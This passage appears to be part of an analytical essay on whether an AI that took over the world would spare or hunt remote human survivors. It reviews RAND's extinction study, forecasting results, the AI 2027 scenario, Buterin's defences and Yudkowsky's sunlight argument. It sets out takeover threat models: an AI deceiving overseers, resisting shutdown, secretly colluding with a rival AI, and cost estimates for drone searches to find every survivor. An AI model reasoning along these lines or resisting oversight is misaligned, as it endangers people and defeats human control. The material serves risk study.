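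So the Qing did not consider every Mongol too dangerous to leave alive. They could make a people safe enough by breaking up its independent leadership, giving its nobles titles and assigning it pastures. Mongols were also useful to the Qing alive, because they made up a large part of the Qing armies.

### Fear of a future rival

An AI could decide, as Qianlong did, that people on poor land were too dangerous to leave alive. Being few might not protect them, just as it did not protect the fugitives on the Manas. Being weak might not protect them either, since the Qing attacked when the Zunghars were least able to resist, and people would be similarly weak just after an AI had taken over the world.

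But the Zunghars already had a state and an army, and they had been fighting the Qing on and off for more than sixty years. Scattered survivors of an AI takeover would have nothing comparable. They could pose a serious threat only by building something later, such as a rival AI, and a village with no computers is far from being able to do that. S could therefore be much lower for most survivors than it was for the Zunghars.

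An AI might also be better placed than Qianlong to end a threat without killing. Qianlong was thousands of kilometres away and could not tell whether a surrender was sincere. An AI that had taken away people's advanced chips and could watch them constantly would not need to trust them. However, the surveillance would still use resources, and unlike the Qing, the AI would get no soldiers or herders in return.

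## RAND's study of whether an AI could kill every human

Qing patrols spent about five years hunting the last Zunghars in the mountains, while the empire supplied them with food and horses. An AI trying to kill every human would face a similar task on every continent. It might also have to do it without supplies such as electricity, because it would have killed the people who ran its power stations.

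In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether an AI could kill every human. RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published the report in May 2025. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Their reason, Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that people are "simply too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed".

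The team then tried to disprove the hypothesis using three hazards that people often describe as threats to the species: nuclear war, disease and global warming. They counted only scenarios that killed every human, so one that killed billions and ended civilisation did not qualify if some people survived. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

This strict definition makes the study unusually relevant to remote peoples. The survival of a few hundred islanders may change the answer to whether everyone would die, even though it wouldn't change an estimate of the damage from a nuclear war.

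### Bombs, disease and heat

The nuclear case was the clearest. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and RAND's researchers concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every one. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

RAND's researchers were more worried about disease. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, they could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To reduce a population of 8.2 billion to 5,000, a disease would have to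 kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

If a disease that would leave 800,000 survivors worldwide infected all 100 inhabitants of a small village, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that any of them lived. Remote people would survive mainly because the disease never reached them. Vermeer therefore thinks an AI's main difficulty would be communities that cut themselves off once they understood what was happening. The Sentinelese already live in isolation, so they would not need to learn of the disease first.

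The third hazard was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change, even if an AI sped it up, would leave somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The authors call this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, although they are unsure what part AI would play in it.

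Distance protects people well against nuclear bombs, and against disease until someone carries the infection in, but not against a hotter atmosphere. The study's reassurance about dispersed populations is therefore strongest for nuclear war. It fails for atmospheric warming, the hazard most like what an AI's industrial expansion might cause even if the AI weren't trying to kill anyone.

### What an AI would need

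Vermeer lists four capabilities and says that an AI lacking any of them would fail. It would need to have extinction as an objective and to control the physical systems that create the danger, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also need to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. Finally, it would need to keep operating without human support.

The last of these matters most for isolated groups. AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still do nearly all of the maintenance. If a pandemic killed enough of them, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report. The AI would still have to reach the surviving communities that had shut themselves away, while power stations were failing and nobody was there to repair them.

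In the ruler's sum, the cost of reach, C, would be highest for the last few groups, and the AI would have to reach them when it had the fewest resources. The Burmese kings had a milder version of this problem when their garrisons ran out of rice in the rainy season, since the garrisons could march home.

An AI might not need to pursue the survivors of a first disaster. RAND notes that a small, scattered population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so people might die out later anyway. Surviving the first disaster is therefore a weaker guarantee against extinction than the figure of a few thousand suggests. Those few thousand would also have to be able to find one another, and scattered survivors of a disease might not be able to.

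### The last 5,000 people

Forecasters had made a similar argument three years earlier. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics over short periods. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

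Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament. The write-up quotes one team that called killing all but 5,000 humans "incredibly difficult". The team thought it would take huge resources to track down enough people, so an AI would have to make extinction its explicit goal. Another team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes.

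The teams also argued that an AI would have little reason to try to kill everyone. One doubted that an AI would search every small island and jungle village for materials, even if it were obsessed with making paperclips. It also doubted that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would see the people there as a threat. Another team compared these people to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate.

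The argument that C is high is separate from the argument that V, the resource value, and S, the security value, are both low. The second could hold even if C were almost zero. The RAND study supports only the first, because it assumes that its hypothetical AI has the objective of killing everyone.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were 2.13 and 12 per cent. Dividing each group's first estimate by its second is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters thought roughly 18 per cent of AI catastrophes on that scale would end in extinction, and that experts thought 25 per cent would. The same division for nuclear war, using the superforecasters' estimates, gives about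 2 per cent.

Even the sceptics seem to have thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than a nuclear war to kill the last few thousand people. That makes sense if some of them were imagining an adversary that, unlike a bomb, keeps acting after the first disaster. Some participants also argued that an advanced AI would invent technologies nobody has thought of, so present-day difficulties would be a poor guide to what it could do.

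The forecasters also underestimated AI progress, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters gave the eventual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. An argument about what AI would find too difficult deserves less weight if the people making it expected slower progress than occurred. But the review doesn't vindicate the pessimists, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

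### Surviving the first blow

In *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, AISafety.info, a website run by specialists and volunteers to answer questions about AI risk, responds directly to the tournament argument. It accepts that many people would survive a nuclear war and that an AI might not see those in remote places as a threat, but objects that they would then have to live alongside whatever the AI built.

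This is the danger from industrial expansion that Greenblatt also describes. A nuclear explosion has a blast radius, and a pandemic can run out of people to infect, but an AI's industry would be limited only by the matter and energy in the solar system. Its expansion could kill the two million people in the Sahara without anyone having to go there.

This reply undercuts the first item on RAND's list. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, and he is probably right about the three hazards they studied. According to the report, nobody could heat the planet enough by mistake because they would have to hide the work from human observers, which assumes that those observers could stop it. An AI that had already taken over would not need to hide, and its factories could heat the Earth even if they weren't built to cause extinction.

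AISafety.info says people might survive if nobody builds a superintelligence, if its makers give it human values, or if someone stops its takeover partway. They might also survive if the AI cares about them a little, perhaps because of a deal. Otherwise, AISafety.info expects a world "too alien to contain biological life". This prediction assumes the AI would want to expand until the Earth is unrecognisable, which the RAND study does not test.

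### Control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, criticised the RAND study soon after it came out. Its post, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone and instead show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. It gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the population.

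The group concludes that an AI would need to do far less to gain control than to kill everyone directly. Once in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter defending the post adds that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

The Dutch figure is weaker evidence than the post suggests. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing, and other countries went on fighting Germany for five years. Also, a government can surrender only the people it governs. If the court of a Burmese kingdom had surrendered, the hill villages outside its control would have been just as hard to find.

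But the order of events is a serious problem for RAND's argument, and the Qing conquest illustrates it better than Rotterdam does. The mass killing came only after the Zunghar state had collapsed. Knowing in 1755 whether the Qing army could kill every Zunghar in one blow would have been little help in predicting what happened next.

Several of the constraints in RAND's study could be weaker for an AI that took control first. It would not have to hide, and it would already control the physical systems. Most importantly, it could leave the engineers and miners alive and make them keep working while it built machines to replace them. RAND's hypothetical AI gets into trouble because it kills the people who maintain it before it can do without them, and a patient AI would have no reason to do that.

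Another commenter objects that losing control of an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity, and that RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that might cause extinction. The objection is fair, since a study of what 12,000 warheads can do can be correct without covering everything else an AI might do. Readers are misled only if they take RAND's findings on three hazards as a conclusion about AI in general.

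In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future but may go on living, even comfortably. They argue that each step towards extinction needs its own evidence. An argument that an AI could take control therefore supports disempowerment, but extinction requires a further reason to think the AI would kill people or let them die. The Observatory's post gives no such reason, saying only that an AI could cause extinction "if desired".

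The effect of unlimited time is also uncertain, but the tournament gives a little evidence of what informed people think. After it ended, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, which they defined partly as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour. The median superforecaster gave a 1 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. The median expert gave 6 per cent and 7 per cent. Superforecasters seem to have thought the extra century would add much of the risk, while experts apparently thought most of the danger would come early. The samples were small, with 23 experts, and the question did not specify what would cause the extinction.

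The RAND study still supports a useful claim, though a narrower one than its hypothesis. An AI that still needs human workers could not quickly kill everyone and expect to keep running. Remote communities would be the hardest to reach, and there are enough of them to restore the species. This claim is about what an AI could do at a particular stage of its development, and it doesn't show whether an AI would want to kill everyone. The obstacles are the effort and risk to the AI, which better machines could reduce.

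### What has changed since May 2025

There is no good evidence that any AI has formed a lasting aim of killing everyone. That item on RAND's list is a goal rather than a skill, so general progress in AI would not necessarily produce it.

Evidence that AI models can deceive people has grown. Vermeer noted in 2025 that developers had seen AI capable of scheming. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the institute's report on losing control of AI, describes models in research settings that deceive evaluators, manipulate operators and change code to avoid being shut down. But fooling an evaluator is much easier than hiding a vast industrial project from several governments.

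AI agents can also now work alone for longer, which would help with almost everything on the list. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that they could not yet work alone for as long as a loss of control would probably require. It also found that the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would have grown more than sixfold between the RAND study and December 2026, so the February judgement may already be out of date.

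AI control of physical systems has also advanced, although people still supervise most of it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a review of robots in critical infrastructure, describes drones and other machines that inspect power lines, pipelines and offshore wind farms and help predict when parts will fail. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. An AI could use these existing robots instead of building its own, but replacing a pylon is much harder than inspecting one.

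An AI's ability to carry on without people has probably advanced least. It would need machines that could mine, refine, build and repair, including the machines that make advanced chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible path in which AI systems first design equipment and manage the people who build it, and dextrous robots later take over the work. If they could replace almost all skilled labour, industry could keep growing without waiting for human workers.

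*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that this change could happen in stages, with an AI depending less on resources under human control as its own industry makes more of what it needs. The paper considers factories in space, which it describes as a massive project with today's technology that might become feasible over several decades to a century. Factories on Earth would presumably be easier, since an AI could start with the ones already here.

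Until then, an AI would need human labour, so it would have a reason to keep people alive, much as the Burmese kings did. But that reason covers only workers such as electricians, miners and chip engineers, and the people who feed them. People in a remote hillside village don't maintain the AI's machines, so they would have to rely on being hard to reach.

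## The AI 2027 scenario: what finding and reaching survivors would cost

How well remoteness protects people depends on how much effort an AI with its own machines would need to find them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which this takes so little effort that drones hunt down the last people alive.

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-writers. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, and they present it as one of many possible futures. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-writer Scott Alexander said that a shorter forecast Kokotajlo published in 2021 could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. In the new scenario, people keep control of AI in the "slowdown" ending and die in the "race"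 ending.

### The race ending

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more reliably than honesty, so it wants to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares about human wishes roughly as much as most people do about the wishes of insects. OpenBrain's safety team finds warning signs, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

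Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives politicians excellent advice and persuades the American armed forces that they need its weapons, while China's AI does the same in Beijing. The two AIs secretly make a deal. In 2029 both countries replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve everyone.

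By early 2030, AI-run factories have filled the special economic zones that governments set aside for them, along with large parts of the ocean. For about three months, the AI Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" and kills most of them with biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines".

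The stated motive is that people are in the way. Consensus-1 isn't angry with them, and by 2030 it has little reason to fear them, because everyone knows that the AIs would win a fight. K, its care for people, is close to zero. Only P, what the AI gives up by sparing them, changes during those three months, and it rises once the AI has used up the undefended land. People survive the first part of the expansion by being ignored, as the Sentinelese were in 1951.

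In this scenario, an AI that avoids cities when it builds would start on the emptiest land, so factories could reach herders on a steppe or hunters in the Arctic while life in London or Shanghai was still comfortable.

The motive explains the killing in the cities better than the pursuit of survivors afterwards. Someone sealed in a bunker takes up almost no land. Submarine crews might have nuclear weapons, and Agent-5's instructions included eliminating potential threats, so a small security value, S, may explain why the drones go after them. AI 2027 doesn't give a separate reason, perhaps because its writers thought none was necessary if the drones were already there and had no better use.

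The ending also depends on the AI having particular goals. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the group had given those goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and added that any specific guess about an AI's aims is unlikely to be right. According to a note to the scenario, if Earth were special to Agent-4, it could preserve the planet and take its materials from Mercury and the asteroids. The ending could therefore happen even if the AI were able to spare people, as long as it saw no reason to.

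### How the dates have moved

When the scenario came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top experts at almost all mental work. Their median forecasts were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026, those medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group had never made a confident prediction, though several newspapers presented the change as a retreat from one.

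AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the median forecasts forward by about a year and a half, after coding agents improved faster than the group expected. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed.

The biggest change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. In the scenario, this AI arrives in August 2027. The forecast changed mainly because METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

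These dates are for AI that does research. The robots that fill the prairies come later in the scenario and depend on mines, factories and power stations, so the dates are much weaker evidence of when an AI could search the Earth for survivors.

### The machines and the search

When the old kingdoms sent a second expedition into the hills, it needed about as many porters and as much rice as the first. When a hundred Qing soldiers spent two days chasing four people along the Manas, they could do nothing else during that time.

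An AI's costs could be very different, because most of the expense would be in building its fleet of machines. That cost is fixed, so it would be the same whether the AI searched one valley or a thousand. The marginal cost of one more search would be mainly power, wear on the machines, and time they could have spent on other work. People who expect an AI to reach everyone often assume that this marginal cost would be close to zero.

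The fixed cost in *AI 2027* is huge, but the AI's future victims pay much of it. Investors put trillions of dollars into the economic zones, and human workers build the factories while Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and smart glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. Governments order the weapons because they fear each other. So when Consensus-1 turns on people in 2030, it doesn't have to build a fleet to do it.

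The growth rate behind this is speculative. Today's economy doubles about every twenty years, while the scenario's robot economy doubles in about one. One argument for this rate is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But cars don't build car factories, and a car factory buys its steel, chips and machine tools from other firms. A robot economy would have to make all of these itself, at least once it stopped trading with people.

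Robots are still far from that, since people supervise and repair most of them. If an AI tried to search the whole Earth now, C would include much of the cost of automating industry. The marginal cost comes close to zero only after that automation is in place.

### What it would take to look everywhere

Commercial satellites already do some of the searching. Planet Labs, an American company, has more than 200 satellites and photographs nearly all the world's land almost every day, according to the investor newsletter *PLANET LABS PBC*. Most of these images show details three to five metres across. A person would be too small to see, but a clearing 30 metres wide would fill between 36 and 100 pixels. The company also has satellites that show details of 40 centimetres, enough to see a hut or a canoe.

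Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for Fourth Quarter and Full Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists revenue of $308 million for the year to January 2026. The company took in somewhat more cash than it spent, so photographing the world's land every day seems to cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than billions.

To look for people themselves, an AI might use small aircraft with heat cameras. Suppose each one can survey 100 square kilometres a day and costs $10,000. Both numbers are assumptions. Land covers about 149 million square kilometres, and in 30 days one aircraft would survey 3,000 of them, so a single pass over all land would need

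149,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 50,000 aircraft.

The survey aircraft would cost $500 million. A world economy of $100 trillion a year produces that much in goods and services in just over two and a half minutes. If each aircraft took as much effort to make as one of the scenario's robots, the factories of late 2028 could build the whole fleet in a day and a half.

One more search would cost even less. If an aircraft lasts for 500 days of flying, each day uses up $20 of its purchase price. Searching an area the size of North Sentinel, about 60 square kilometres, would take less than a day and cost about $12 plus power.

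That figure is far too low for North Sentinel itself, because forest covers the island. Heat cameras work poorly through a thick canopy, so machines might have to fly or crawl between the trees. If each machine searched only one square kilometre a day, which is another invented figure, searching the island would take 60 machine-days and cost $1,200. At that rate, the world's forests, which cover roughly 40 million square kilometres, would be by far the most expensive part of the search.

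| One pass in 30 days | Area (million sq km) | Assumed coverage per machine per day | Machines needed | Cost at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All land, from above | 149 | 100 sq km | 50,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Forests, below the canopy | 40 | 1 sq km | 1.3 million | $13 billion |
| The sea surface | 361 | 100 sq km | 120,000 | $1.2 billion |

Together these come to about $15 billion, thirty times the original figure but still only 0.015 per cent of a year's world output.

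### What the sum leaves out

The calculation covers only the cost of looking at every place once, and finding every person would take much more. Deer, cattle and sun-warmed rocks also show up on a heat camera. If there were one false alarm per square kilometre of land and each cost $10 to check, the checks would cost about $1.5 billion, three times as much as the aircraft.

People can also hide. A family that heard an aircraft could wait in a cave until it left, and if aircraft passed only once a month, the family could then spend weeks in the open. An AI would need about 1.5 million aircraft, costing $15 billion, to survey all land every day. Daily surveys would make hiding much harder, since people have to collect water and food, and most hill farmers have fields that would be visible from the air. Small bands of foragers would leave fewer traces than farmers.

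The table's entry for the sea surface doesn't include submarines, which cameras in the air can't find hundreds of metres down. The scenario's notes include a suggestion to follow nuclear submarines with undersea drones, and a guess that a few thousand drones might be needed. The crew of an undetected submarine would still run out of food eventually.

Upkeep matters more the longer the search lasts. Replacing worn-out aircraft in the basic fleet would cost $365 million a year, at $20 a day per aircraft. This is cheap only if factories can still make the replacements and machines can still do the repairs. If the AI's supply chain were broken, its fleet would shrink every month.

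Satellites regularly photograph North Sentinel Island, but nobody knows how many people live there, which suggests that daily pictures are not enough. But India has chosen not to look very hard, and an AI that wanted an exact count would not worry about frightening the islanders.

None of these omissions seems large enough to restore the old argument that survivors would not be worth the cost. Even if the basic survey cost a hundred times as much, it would come to $50 billion, or 0.05 per cent of world output. The dispersal that RAND's researchers stressed would still hinder an AI that relied on human engineers, but it could be a minor expense for a self-sufficient robot economy.

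An AI that had no use for an island and expected no threat from its people would gain nothing by spending even $1,200 on a search for them. But when C is that small, even a small V or S would satisfy V + S > C. One year of the invented $10 million annual earnings from North Sentinel and its waters would pay for more than eight thousand such searches.

### Buterin's reply

The survey sum assumes that nobody interferes. The best-known objection to that assumption is *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025 by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It points out that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves, even though medicine cures most diseases by 2029. Buterin argues that if one AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI ought to be able to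 put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

Most of his detail is about disease. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a further factor of 3, and modestly stronger immune defences by a further factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 brings that down to one or less, so an outbreak would stop growing. Constant testing for unfamiliar genetic material would also make it hard for a disease to spread around the world unnoticed.

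These are rough guesses, and they can be multiplied together only if each measure works independently of the others. A designed disease could also be harder to stop than measles. Buterin accepts that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't expect people to win it cleanly. He argues that they may not have to, because an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, and a high probability that its attack would at least partly fail could deter it.

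A small calculation shows how strong this deterrent might be. Suppose an AI's present position is worth 100 to it, and killing everyone would add 1 by freeing some land. If the attack failed, the survivors would destroy half of what it had, a loss of 50. With q as the chance of failure, attacking pays only if

(1 − q) × 1 > q × 50,

which is true only when q is below about 2 per cent. The AI would hold back over a fairly small risk, because it has so little to gain.

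An AI that feared people would accept a much higher chance of failure. If it also thought that removing people was worth 20 in security, the gain would be 21, and it would attack unless the chance of failure was above about 30 per cent. Defences strong enough to deter an AI that only wants land may be far too weak to deter one that is afraid. They could even add to its fear if it couldn't tell them apart from preparations for an attack.

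*AI 2027* already includes a version of Buterin's deterrent. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but it decides against one because people could probably still switch it off. Consensus-1 also waits unusually long, until it is almost certain to succeed. The risk of failure deters both AIs, and each responds by eliminating it. A deterrent would therefore have to withstand years of effort to undermine it, much of which would look like help.

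### Who controls the defences

Buterin knows that his defences could end up in the wrong hands, and he sets three conditions for them to work. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. It must also be unable to hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once. Finally, it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

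If those conditions hold, an attacker has to spend resources on overcoming resistance as well as on aircraft, so it again has to weigh the cost of attacking against the benefit. If they fail, better technology may not help at all, because a city whose sensors and drones take orders from Consensus-1 has bought part of the fleet that will be used against it.

All three fail in the race ending. The American armed forces take humans out of the loop and let Agent-5 into their weapons, and AIs capture governments and the media. The second-strongest AI, which Buterin expects to put filters in people's buildings, has made a deal with the strongest. His argument needs a defender that is loyal to people and not merely a rival of the leading AI. (Greenblatt's estimate of deaths also considers worlds with several competing AIs.)

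Buterin thinks security might or might not be controlled locally. Governments might all buy from one supplier, or they might choose open technology that they can inspect and run themselves. The choice is mostly political, and they would have to make it before knowing which AI they were defending against.

He admits he is more hopeful about defending against hacking than most security specialists. If software developers have AI tools as good as the attackers', they can find the flaws in their own programs before releasing them. This seems right in the long run, at least for programs simple enough to check thoroughly. But in August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents.

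Buterin wants people to defend themselves against persuasion with AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. He thinks it might be enough at first to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. But the loyalty of those AIs is in doubt. In the scenario, OpenBrain used older models to monitor Agent-4, and they were too weak to understand most of what it was doing.

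Buterin's arguments also depend on timing. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says they get stronger the longer it takes to arrive. He also says defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of the rest. The forecasts of November 2026 leave less time to refit the world's buildings. If AI research speeds up as sharply as they imply, a lead of a few months could also become a very large one.

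Even a successful deterrent might not protect everyone. Buterin's measures suit places with laboratories, factories and reliable power. An AI deterred from attacking a well-defended city could still build on the land of a forest people with no sensors, as states took the easy valleys and left the difficult hills. Those people would be safe only if a well-defended group treated an attack on them as an attack on itself. Filters and sensors also would not stop an AI's factories from heating the planet. To prevent that, the defenders would need enough power to refuse the AI more land and energy. The governments in the scenario still formally had that power in 2030, but they agreed when Consensus-1 asked to expand.

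## Yudkowsky's sunlight calculation: whether an AI would want Earth too

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 kills people because they are in the way of its factories. An AI that could leave the planet might seem not to need their land, since Earth has a tiny share of the Solar System's matter and energy, and nobody lives on the asteroids. Effective accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, often conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone even if it cared nothing for people.

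Eliezer Yudkowsky answered them in September 2024 with *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and campaigning group he co-founded. He accepts that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing Earth, but argues that it still would not do so.

### A gap worth $77

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with orbiting solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm). It would have to leave a gap to keep Earth in daylight.

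Yudkowsky measures the gap by the light that would pass through it. Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun with a radius D of 150 million kilometres, which is the distance to Earth. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, whose area is 4πD². Earth has a radius R of about 6,400 kilometres and catches only the light that falls on a disc of area πR². Its share is

πR² ÷ 4πD² = ¼ × (R ÷ D)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

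or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky puts the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, at $170 billion. The same share of that is $77.

Yudkowsky says Arnault won't give you $77 just because he is rich. Commenters on the LessWrong repost of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. But Yudkowsky's narrower point is that Arnault's fortune lets him afford a $77 cookie without giving him a reason to want one. Even if Arnault spent at random, he probably wouldn't buy the cookie, because he would run out of money after 2.2 billion purchases of that size and there are far more things than that to spend money on.

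In the terms used earlier, P, what an AI would give up to spare people, is minute, but K is zero for an AI that doesn't care about them. Another commenter noted that the AI would also have other stars to use, which might shrink Earth's share by a further factor of 10²⁰. That would help people greatly if the AI cared about them even very slightly, but not if it didn't care at all. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the size of space can't protect anyone by itself. Whether an AI would care slightly is a separate question, which Greenblatt addresses when estimating deaths.

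One commenter on the essay tried to bring back the king's calculation, in which V and S have to exceed C. The commenter argued that the United States could easily invade Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would gain even less than the little it would spend. Killing people might likewise take an AI slightly more resources than their atoms would provide. This argument is sound if the AI has to go after people to get their atoms. It doesn't work for sunlight, because collectors all around the Sun would darken Earth even if none were aimed at it.

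An AI would have a good reason to start with the Sun rather than some emptier part of space. *On Eating the Sun*, a January 2025 post by jessicata, points out that the Sun has the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The post treats that mass as raw material for computers, since physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy can do, and mass is a form of energy. Sunlight reaches Earth in eight minutes, but the next star is 4.25 light-years away, so even a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light would take more than four years to get there.

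### What the gap would really cost

The $77 figure assumes a gap that is exactly the size of Earth and moves with it. Collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than Earth, so they would keep crossing the line between Earth and the Sun. The AI could steer each one aside as it neared that line, or it could keep a whole ring clear so that Earth had sunlight throughout its orbit.

The ring would be as wide as Earth and run right round the sphere. Its area would be 2πD × 2R, and its share of the sphere would be

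(2πD × 2R) ÷ 4πD² = R ÷ D ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵.

That is about 4 parts in 100,000, almost 100,000 times as much as the disc. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $7 million.

Even the ring is too narrow, because both calculations treat the Sun as a point of light. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and the collectors would also have to avoid blocking light from its edges. If they orbited at Mercury's distance, the ring would have to cover about 0.7 per cent of the sphere to leave Earth's daylight undimmed, which is equivalent to $1.3 billion. Most of the light passing through such a ring would miss Earth, though, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. With careful design, the energy it gave up could still be close to the original $77, plus the energy used for steering.

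Leaving a gap in the collectors might not be enough, either. A commenter pointed out that the collectors would give off heat, and that Earth would receive about as much energy from them in infrared as it does from the Sun in daylight. Doubling the incoming energy would raise Earth's absolute temperature by about a fifth, or roughly 50°C. The AI would have to direct the heat elsewhere or build a shield. The commenter thought this would take few extra resources, but it is one more thing an indifferent AI would have no reason to do.

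An AI that wanted only to keep people alive could do it with far less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. Growing food the usual way would take much more, because crops turn only about 1 per cent of sunlight into food, but still less than a thousandth of the total.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
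|---|---|---|
| Light falling on Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion | $77 |
| A permanent ring, if the Sun were a point | 4 parts in 100,000 | $7 million |
| A permanent ring at Mercury's distance, for the real Sun | 0.7 per cent | $1.3 billion |
| Power for 8 billion human bodies | 2 parts in a thousand trillion | 0.04 cents |

In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky uses the 800 gigawatts against the accelerationists' argument. He argues that if people knew how to make an AI want them alive, they would not need the Solar System to be large, because a small part of the sunlight falling on Earth would be enough.

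### Heat, land and pollution on Earth

People would probably be in danger long before an AI finished a Dyson swarm. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, sketched a plan in which machines take Mercury apart to build one. The work would take 31 years, but the machines would move most of the material in the last four, so Earth's sunlight would hardly change before then. An AI following such a plan would have decades to expand its industry on Earth.

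Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this industry is a much more important and more plausible danger than blocked sunlight. He was replying to Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us* and, like Greenblatt, was worried about the by-products of rapid growth.

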